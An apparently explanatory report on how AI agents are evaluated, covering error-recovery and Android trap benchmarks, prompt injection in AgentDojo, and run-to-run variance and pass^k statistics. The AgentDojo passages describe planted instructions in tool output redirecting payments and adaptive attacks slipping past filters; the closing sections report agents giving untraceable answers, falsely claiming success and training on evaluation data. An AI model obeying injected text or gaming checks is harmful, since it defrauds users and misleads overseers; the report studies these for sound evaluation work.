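| Stops repeating a call that keeps failing | 92.1 | 56.3 | 91.2 |
| Picks the right tool for the next part | 53.7 | 22.1 | 51.6 |
| Overall | 69.0 | 55.8 | 65.2 |

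GPT-4o rarely retries but still comes first overall, because retrying makes up only 5% of the score and the two steps after it make up 45%. If detection, correction, retrying and moving on counted equally, Llama 3.1 70B would lead GPT-4o by about 66 to 60. When a service often times out for a few seconds, retrying may be the most useful of these skills.

Huang and colleagues used GPT-4o to write many of the errors and acknowledge that its biases may have entered the data. They also compare each step with one expected action, so a model that takes a different but sensible action can lose points. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are little evidence of how well current agents recover.

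### Pop-ups and frozen screens: AnTrap

Gan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Android GUI Agents Robust Against Runtime Anomalies?*, tested agents that operate an Android phone by looking at screenshots and choosing where to tap, swipe or type. Their benchmark, AnTrap, has 236 tasks on an emulated phone and ten kinds of trap that can disturb a run. Some traps show a pop-up, which may be a permission request, a dialog box, a notification or a full-screen advertisement. Others freeze the screen, so that the agent's commands have no effect for one or more steps. Still others return the phone to its home screen, show the agent an outdated screenshot or move its taps by 20 to 50 pixels. Every disturbed run had exactly one trap.

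| Tasks passed | No trap | Pop-up | Frozen screen | Average over traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 94.1% | 94.1% | 93.2% | 93.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 74.2% | 64.8% | 63.1% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 72.9% | 61.9% | 63.6% | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.3% | 55.1% | 50.0% | 56.6% |
| GUI-Owl-7B | 63.1% | 43.2% | 42.4% | 47.7% |

All 16 models did worse on average with traps. By the robustness ratio, Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept 90% of its original score and GUI-Owl-7B, a small open model, kept 76%. People kept 99%, though Gan and colleagues tested them only on the six kinds of trap that make sense for a person. The human result shows that the tasks remained possible and that the traps were easy to get around.

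These percentages are pass@3, so a trap that ruins one run does not count if another of the three succeeds, and the loss in a single run may be larger. Gan and colleagues allowed 15% more steps than in the clean version, but a screen could stay frozen for up to a quarter of the original limit. The longest freezes therefore left an agent with fewer usable steps than in the clean version, and some of those failures may reflect a lack of steps rather than confusion.

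### Instructions planted in tool responses: AgentDojo

AgentDojo, a 2024 benchmark, tests agents with hostile content. A user asks for something ordinary, such as paying a bill, and a tool returns text in which an attacker has hidden an instruction, for example to send money elsewhere. Version 1.2.1 has 949 test cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal, according to *SecOPD* (2026). Of these, 560 involve office work, 144 banking, 140 travel and 105 the messaging service Slack.

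Evaluators report how often the agent completes the user's task with and without an attack, and how often the attacker succeeds. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) measured all three rates for GPT-4o with several defences.

| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | User's task, no attack | User's task, under attack | Attacker's goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 83.0% | 50.0% | 57.7% |
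| Detector for planted instructions | 41.5% | 21.1% | 8.0% |
| Repeating the user's request | 85.5% | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model that cleans tool responses | 74.1% | 69.2% | 0.0% |

Without a defence, the last two figures add up to 107.7%, so GPT-4o did what both the user and the attacker wanted in at least 7.7% of the attacked runs. A user who looked only at the finished task would not have noticed the attack. All three figures are needed to judge the detector, because it stops most attacks but also halves the agent's success when nobody is attacking.

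Faults in the benchmark caused part of the apparent damage. In some tasks, the planted text replaced information the agent needed, such as the amounts on the bill, so even an agent that ignored the attacker would fail. In another, the grader required exactly one new message in the recipient's inbox, so it failed an agent that sent the right message plus an extra one. After Bhagwatkar and colleagues repaired such faults, GPT-4o's success under a different standard attack rose from 60.9% to 72.2%. If its score without an attack stayed near 83%, the repairs removed about half of the measured loss.

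### Whether the trouble is realistic

How far an agent's score drops depends on what the evaluator adds to the test. In *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, Iannillo and Owotogbe (2026) used a deliberately harsh mix of faults, many of them permanent and so impossible to overcome by retrying. The agents' average task-completion score fell from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and a 120-billion-parameter model kept no larger a share of its score than a 20-billion-parameter one. The mixed faults in ReliabilityBench were mostly temporary and had little effect in one of Gupta's two experiments. Neither result predicts how an agent would perform with a particular company's tools.

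Researchers can choose realistic problems to test by watching agents work. Before building AnTrap, Gan and colleagues had agents attempt 600 everyday tasks on physical phones and sorted what went wrong into categories. They also had people check a sample of AnTrap's tasks to see whether each trap could plausibly occur and whether the task was still possible. Of the tasks checked, 91% met every criterion, and the researchers revised the others.

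They do not report how often each problem occurs, however, and a real phone does not put an obstacle in every task. If a share q of real runs meets a trap, the expected score is

(1 − q) × score without traps + q × score with traps

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 and a trap in one run out of ten, this gives 73.4%, less than a point below the clean score. The 66.5% measures how well the agent copes when something goes wrong, and a company would need its own failure rates to forecast performance from it.

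### Learning the traps

Developers can train an agent on a published set of traps or attacks, just as they can train it on published tasks. Gan and colleagues deliberately trained GUI-Owl-7B with pop-ups, using 600 tasks that did not overlap with the test, and its score with pop-ups rose from 43.2% to 54.2%. Training with frozen screens raised the score with frozen screens only from 42.4% to 44.9%. When they mixed all ten traps in training, the score with pop-ups reached only 46.2%. The gain from pop-up training is useful on phones that show pop-ups, but it does not show that the agent copes better with the unexpected in general.

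The problem is more serious with attacks, because a real attacker can change tactics when an attack fails. *AutoDojo* (2026) generates new attacks for AgentDojo's tasks. When DeepSeek-v4-Pro ran behind a filter, the standard attack never succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded in 8.2% of cases. A developer who tested only the standard attack would not have seen that the protection was incomplete. The filter also lowered the agent's success on ordinary tasks from 89.5% to 54.4%. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), Meta's report on one of its models, uses a version of AgentDojo in which another language model revises each attack up to six times. Such a test is harder to learn, but its results depend on how good the attacking model is, so scores from different attackers are not comparable.

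### Rewording and memorised tasks

Rewording a task can reveal that a model has memorised it. A model that recalls an answer from the exact wording of a question may fail to recall it when the wording changes, so its score falls although the task is no harder. But scores can also fall without memorisation. Gupta wrote new tasks with invented flights and customers, so neither model could have learned the bookings in training, but rewording still lowered each model's score by between 6 and 9 points.

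Some of that loss may have occurred because rewording made the requests harder. A request with a correction halfway through takes more care to read than the original, even if the right booking is the same. A paraphrase can also change the task. If "the cheapest flight" becomes "a cheap flight", a customer might accept either of two inexpensive flights, but the grader still accepts only one. Gupta does not report that people checked the reworded requests for such changes.

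A score that holds steady when a task is reworded doesn't rule out memorisation either. In Chen and colleagues' tests on SWE-bench Verified, rewording only the issues barely changed the scores, but changing names in the code lowered them. The models had apparently learned the code well enough to recognise it however the issue was worded.

Evaluators can separate the effects of memorization and difficulty by making the same changes to tasks that are newer than the model, as Chen and colleagues did on a small scale.

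## The same test run many times: 60,000 attempts at SWE-bench Verified

An agent's score can change even when the tasks, tools and wording stay the same. Many developers still run an agent only once on each SWE-bench Verified task and publish the share it passes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, measured how much that share varies by chance. They tested Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview (a version of Qwen3-32B with extra training in coding) and Devstral 2, a larger coding model from Mistral. They ran each model in two scaffolds: nano-agent, a minimal one they wrote, and R2E-Gym, which DeepSWE-preview's developers had used to train that model.

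They also tried two values of temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is. One was the value recommended for the model, and the other was 0, at which the model should always choose the most probable token. This made 12 configurations, each of which attempted all 500 tasks ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs.

### How far one round can mislead

The table shows half of the configurations. The standard deviation is roughly the typical distance between one round's score and the average.

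| Model and scaffold | Temperature | Average score | Worst and best round | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9% | 21.4–26.4% | 1.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, R2E-Gym | 0 | 22.3% | 19.8–25.2% | 1.8 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4% | 28.8–32.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, nano-agent | 0 | 20.4% | 18.2–21.4% | 1.0 |
| DeepSWE, R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4% | 31.6–37.0% | 1.5 |
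| Devstral 2, nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5% | 61.8–65.0% | 1.1 |

In each of the 12 configurations, the best round beat the worst by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points, and the standard deviation ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points. Lowering the temperature to 0 left the standard deviation unchanged or raised it in every case, and it was above 1.5 points in three of the six configurations at that setting. DeepSWE's average in nano-agent also fell by 11 points.

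If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two teams that each test the same agent once will report scores at least two points apart about a third of the time. A developer who runs ten rounds and publishes only the best will report a score that is, on average, about 2.3 points above the agent's true average. Chance does not explain much larger differences. Devstral 2 scored 63.5% in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym, and one round in each would have been enough to show that the scaffold mattered.

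### Why identical runs diverge

At temperatures above 0, random sampling soon makes two runs differ, and every later token depends on the ones before it. When DeepSWE ran in nano-agent, the median pair of runs diverged at the fifth token.

At a temperature of 0, runs differ because computers round their results. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on the hardware and on how many other requests the server is handling. If two tokens are almost equally probable, this small difference can decide which one the model writes. DeepSWE's runs stayed identical for longer at this setting, but the median pair still diverged at token 56.

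In one Django task, the agent has to let programmers loop over a Paginator, an object that splits a long list into pages. Two runs of Qwen3-32B at a temperature of 0 shared their first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the new code in the wrong place and broke the program. The other searched the whole directory, read more of the code and passed.

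Bjarnason and colleagues expect results to vary more between runs on longer tasks, because a small difference has more steps in which to grow, but they did not test this. In *Beyond pass@1*, Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026) ran ten open models on 396 tasks that would take a person from a few minutes to more than two hours. On software tasks, the average share of the work agents completed correctly fell from 0.90 for the shortest tasks to 0.44 for the longest, while on document tasks it barely changed. But their measure of how variation grows with length compares different tasks, not repeated runs of the same task, so it doesn't show whether runs vary more on longer tasks.

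### How many rounds a comparison needs

Suppose a developer changes an agent and wants to know whether the new version is better. Let σ be the standard deviation of a single round's score, δ the true gain, and n the number of rounds run for each version. The average score over n rounds has a standard deviation of σ/√n, so the difference between the two versions' averages has a standard deviation of σ√(2/n).

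To keep false alarms to 5%, the developer should announce a difference only if it is at least 1.96 times this size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain, the gain has to exceed that threshold by a further 0.84 times. The requirement is therefore

δ ≥ (1.96 + 0.84) × σ√(2/n)

which rearranges to

n ≥ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ²/δ²

For σ = 1.5 and a gain of two points, the result is 15.68 × 2.25 / 4 = 8.8, or nine rounds of each version. For a gain of one point, it is 35.3, or 36 rounds. Both match the numbers from Bjarnason and colleagues, who calculated the requirement for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations in their experiment.

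| True gain | σ = 0.7 | σ = 1.5 | σ = 1.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 rounds | 36 | 51 |
| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many rounds. The developer also needs to know σ to use the formula, and can't estimate it from a single round. Even ten rounds give only a rough estimate, since a measured σ of 1.5 could mean a true σ anywhere from about 1.0 to 2.7. If it were 2.7, detecting a two-point gain would take 30 rounds of each version instead of nine.

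### More rounds or more tasks

A developer may want to know how well an agent repairs software in general, not only how it does on these 500 tasks. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, separate the uncertainty that comes from the runs from the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. If the tasks are a random sample, and the agent attempts each of M tasks N times, the variance of its score (the square of the standard deviation) is

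variance = (τ² + v/N) / M

Here τ² measures how much the agent's true chance of passing differs from task to task, and v is the average of p(1 − p) over the tasks, where p is the chance of passing a given task. More runs reduce only the term containing v.

For DeepSWE in R2E-Gym, chance in the runs gives the score from a single round a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and the formula implies that the choice of tasks has an effect of about the same size. Because variances add, the combined standard deviation is 2.1 points. Averaging ten rounds would reduce the contribution of the runs to 0.5 points, but the total only to 1.6.

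If the number of runs is fixed and new tasks are easy to obtain, then by the formula it is best to attempt as many tasks as possible once each. But SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, and they are not a random sample of software repairs. Milletarì and Kundu warn that more attempts "cannot correct an unrepresentative task mix". Repeated rounds are more useful for comparing two agents on the same tasks, because much of the uncertainty about the choice of tasks then cancels out.

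### Passing once and passing every time

Repeated runs also allow an evaluator to estimate pass@k (at least one of k runs passes) and pass^k (all k pass). If an agent attempts a task n times and passes c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, and is zero if b is larger than a. Both formulas imagine drawing k of the n recorded runs at random. Pass@k is one minus the chance of drawing only failures, and pass^k is the chance of drawing only successes. The benchmark's figure is the average over all tasks.

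If an agent passes a task in six of eight runs, its pass@1 is 6/8 = 0.75. For k = 4, there are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the eight runs. Every choice includes at least one success, because the agent failed only twice, so pass@4 is 1.00. In C(6, 4) = 15 of the choices, all four runs are successes, so pass^4 is 15/70 = 0.21. Raising 0.75 to the fourth power would instead give 0.32. This shortcut overestimates pass^4 on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power more than an equally unlucky set lowers it.

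Two agents with a pass@1 of 50% can be very different to work with. One might pass the same half of the tasks on every run, while the other has an even chance of passing any task on each run.

| | Steady agent | Erratic agent |
|---|---|---|
| pass@1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| pass@4 | 0.50 | 0.94 |
| pass^4 | 0.50 | 0.06 |

On 500 tasks, the steady agent would get the same score in every round, while the erratic agent's score would have a standard deviation of 2.2 points. A company could learn which jobs to give the steady agent. It could use the erratic agent only if a person or a reliable test checked each result and the agent tried again after each failure. That may be practical for code, but a refund sent to the wrong customer is hard to take back, so pass^k is the better guide for that kind of work.

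Real agents fall between the two. DeepSWE in R2E-Gym had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. With the same 34.4% chance on every task, it would have had a pass@5 of 88% and a pass^5 of 0.5%. Devstral 2 in nano-agent was steadier, with 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures. DeepSWE's pass@5 and pass^5 are 37.4 points apart. Bjarnason and colleagues give 24.9 points as the largest gap between best-case and worst-case performance, but in their results that figure is the largest gain from pass@1 to pass@5.

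### Tasks that agents pass only sometimes

Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench in 2024. Khanal and colleagues report that GPT-4o passed 61% of the retail tasks in a single run but only 25% in all eight runs. They label the lower figure "pass@8", although it is pass^8.

Current models are still inconsistent on harder work. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) examined leaderboard submissions for the 66 tasks of Terminal-Bench 4.0. The study took five runs per task for each model and treated the earliest as the recorded result. It also counted the tasks whose result changed between runs, and the last two columns of the table are derived from that count.

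| Tasks passed, out of 66 | In the recorded run | At least once in five | Every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 52 | 34 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 43 | 50 | 22 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 37 | 46 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 34 | 46 | 22 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19 | 36 | 8 |

Fable 5.1 passed nine more tasks than Opus 5 in the recorded run, but each model had 22 tasks that it passed in every run. GPT-6.1 Sol passed fewer tasks than Fable 5.1 in the recorded run, but it had more tasks that it passed in every run. Each submission used its own harness and settings, so some of the inconsistency may come from those rather than the models. A few tasks have fewer than five runs because Sediqin and colleagues excluded runs that failed for technical reasons.

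The same researchers ran Claude Sonnet 4.6 five times on 87 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional tasks such as pricing a financial option. The model passed 24 tasks at least once but only 12 every time. A single run would have counted some of the other 12 as passes and the rest as failures. The result changed between runs on only 22 of the 87 tasks, and the median task's score hardly moved.

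Measurements of consistency are noisy. When Sediqin and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same configuration on 50 of the 87 tasks, Sonnet's result changed on 23 of them, compared with about 13 expected from the earlier experiment. Five runs can miss an occasional failure, because an agent with a 90% chance of passing a task will pass five times in a row 59% of the time.

### The same total from different tasks

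*ComponentBench* seems to give a more reassuring answer. It tests whether agents can operate parts of a web page, such as date pickers and sliders. Guan, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran four models twice on 278 of its tasks, with two ways of viewing and controlling the page. No model's total moved by more than 1.4 points, and the main ranking of the models stayed the same.

GPT-5 mini, working only from screenshots, scored 52.5% both times, but 17.3% of the tasks changed result. About 24 tasks went from pass to fail, and the same number from fail to pass. The identical totals were partly luck. If 48 tasks changed in random directions, the two totals would typically differ by about 2.5 percentage points and would match exactly only about one time in nine.

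This result conflicts less with the 60,000 runs than it seems to, because Bjarnason and colleagues compared the best and worst of ten rounds, while Guan and colleagues compared only two. If the standard deviation is 1.5 points, two rounds differ by 1.7 points on average, while the best and worst of ten differ by about 4.6. The tasks in *ComponentBench* are also much shorter, taking a person 2.7 steps on average.

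A stable total is enough to compare overall scores, but a developer who wants to know whether an update broke something also needs to know how many task results change between runs of the same agent. Otherwise, if the updated agent fails 24 tasks that the old one passed, the developer cannot tell whether the update caused the failures.

### What repetition costs

The 60,000 runs used 25.58 billion tokens, or about 426,000 per run. Bjarnason and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B and DeepSWE on their own hardware, which took about 3,500 hours of GPU time for 80 rounds, or 44 hours per round. At that rate, detecting a two-point gain would take about 790 hours for 18 rounds in total across the two versions, and detecting a one-point gain would take about 3,150 hours. A university group may not have that much GPU time for every change it tries.

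An evaluator could save money by repeating mainly the tasks whose results vary, since a task that an agent always passes or always fails adds no noise. But the two experiments with Sonnet show that five runs may not be enough to identify those tasks reliably.

A company that needs an agent for one particular job cannot average over hundreds of tasks. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied such a case with 584 runs of a single task, which was to improve a program that predicts which flights will leave late. They tested each finished program on flights that no agent had seen and scored it by the chance that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In the main experiment, they ran each of six pairings of a coding agent with a model 52 times. The scores from identical runs of a typical pairing varied more than the average scores of the six pairings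 did.

With three runs per agent, the weaker pairing came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. Telling the agents apart reliably would take between 39 and 113 runs of each. With the same model, a run cost $0.08 through an agent called pi and $1.86 through Claude Code, mostly because the provider could reuse more of pi's earlier input at a lower price. At those rates, 113 runs would cost about $9 with pi and $210 with Claude Code.

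### What repetition cannot detect

A memorised fix or an over-helpful simulated customer can help the agent in every run, so repeating the test does not remove this bias. The bias can even make the agent look more dependable. If a memorised fix turns a task that an agent passes half the time into one that it always passes, pass^k goes up and the standard deviation goes down. If the three models that Bjarnason and colleagues tested had seen SWE-bench Verified in training, their results may vary more on new tasks than they did in the 60,000 runs.

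Agents' Last Exam shows that consistent results don't mean an agent earned its answers. Of the five models in the main experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol was the most consistent, and its results changed on only 18% of the 50 repeated tasks. Sediqin and colleagues called a run "gamed" if it gave a required value without any traceable work behind it, for example when the agent entered a correct number that it had not read or computed anywhere. The label doesn't prove that the agent meant to cheat. GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest share of gamed runs, at 50.5% of 97 tasks, and a manual check upheld all 49 verdicts.

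Nine of GPT-5.6 Sol's recorded passes were still passes when the researchers regraded them, and stayed the same over five runs. A test that measured only consistency would have accepted all nine, but the checks for untraceable answers and false claims of success rejected seven of them.

Anyone keeping the best of several attempts also needs to check how the agent got its result. In the main flight-delay experiment, ten of the 312 runs broke the rules on data, for example by training on a file meant only for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. After rejecting such runs, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found that choosing the best of three attempts reliably gave a better program than a single attempt, although three attempts were too few to rank the agents.
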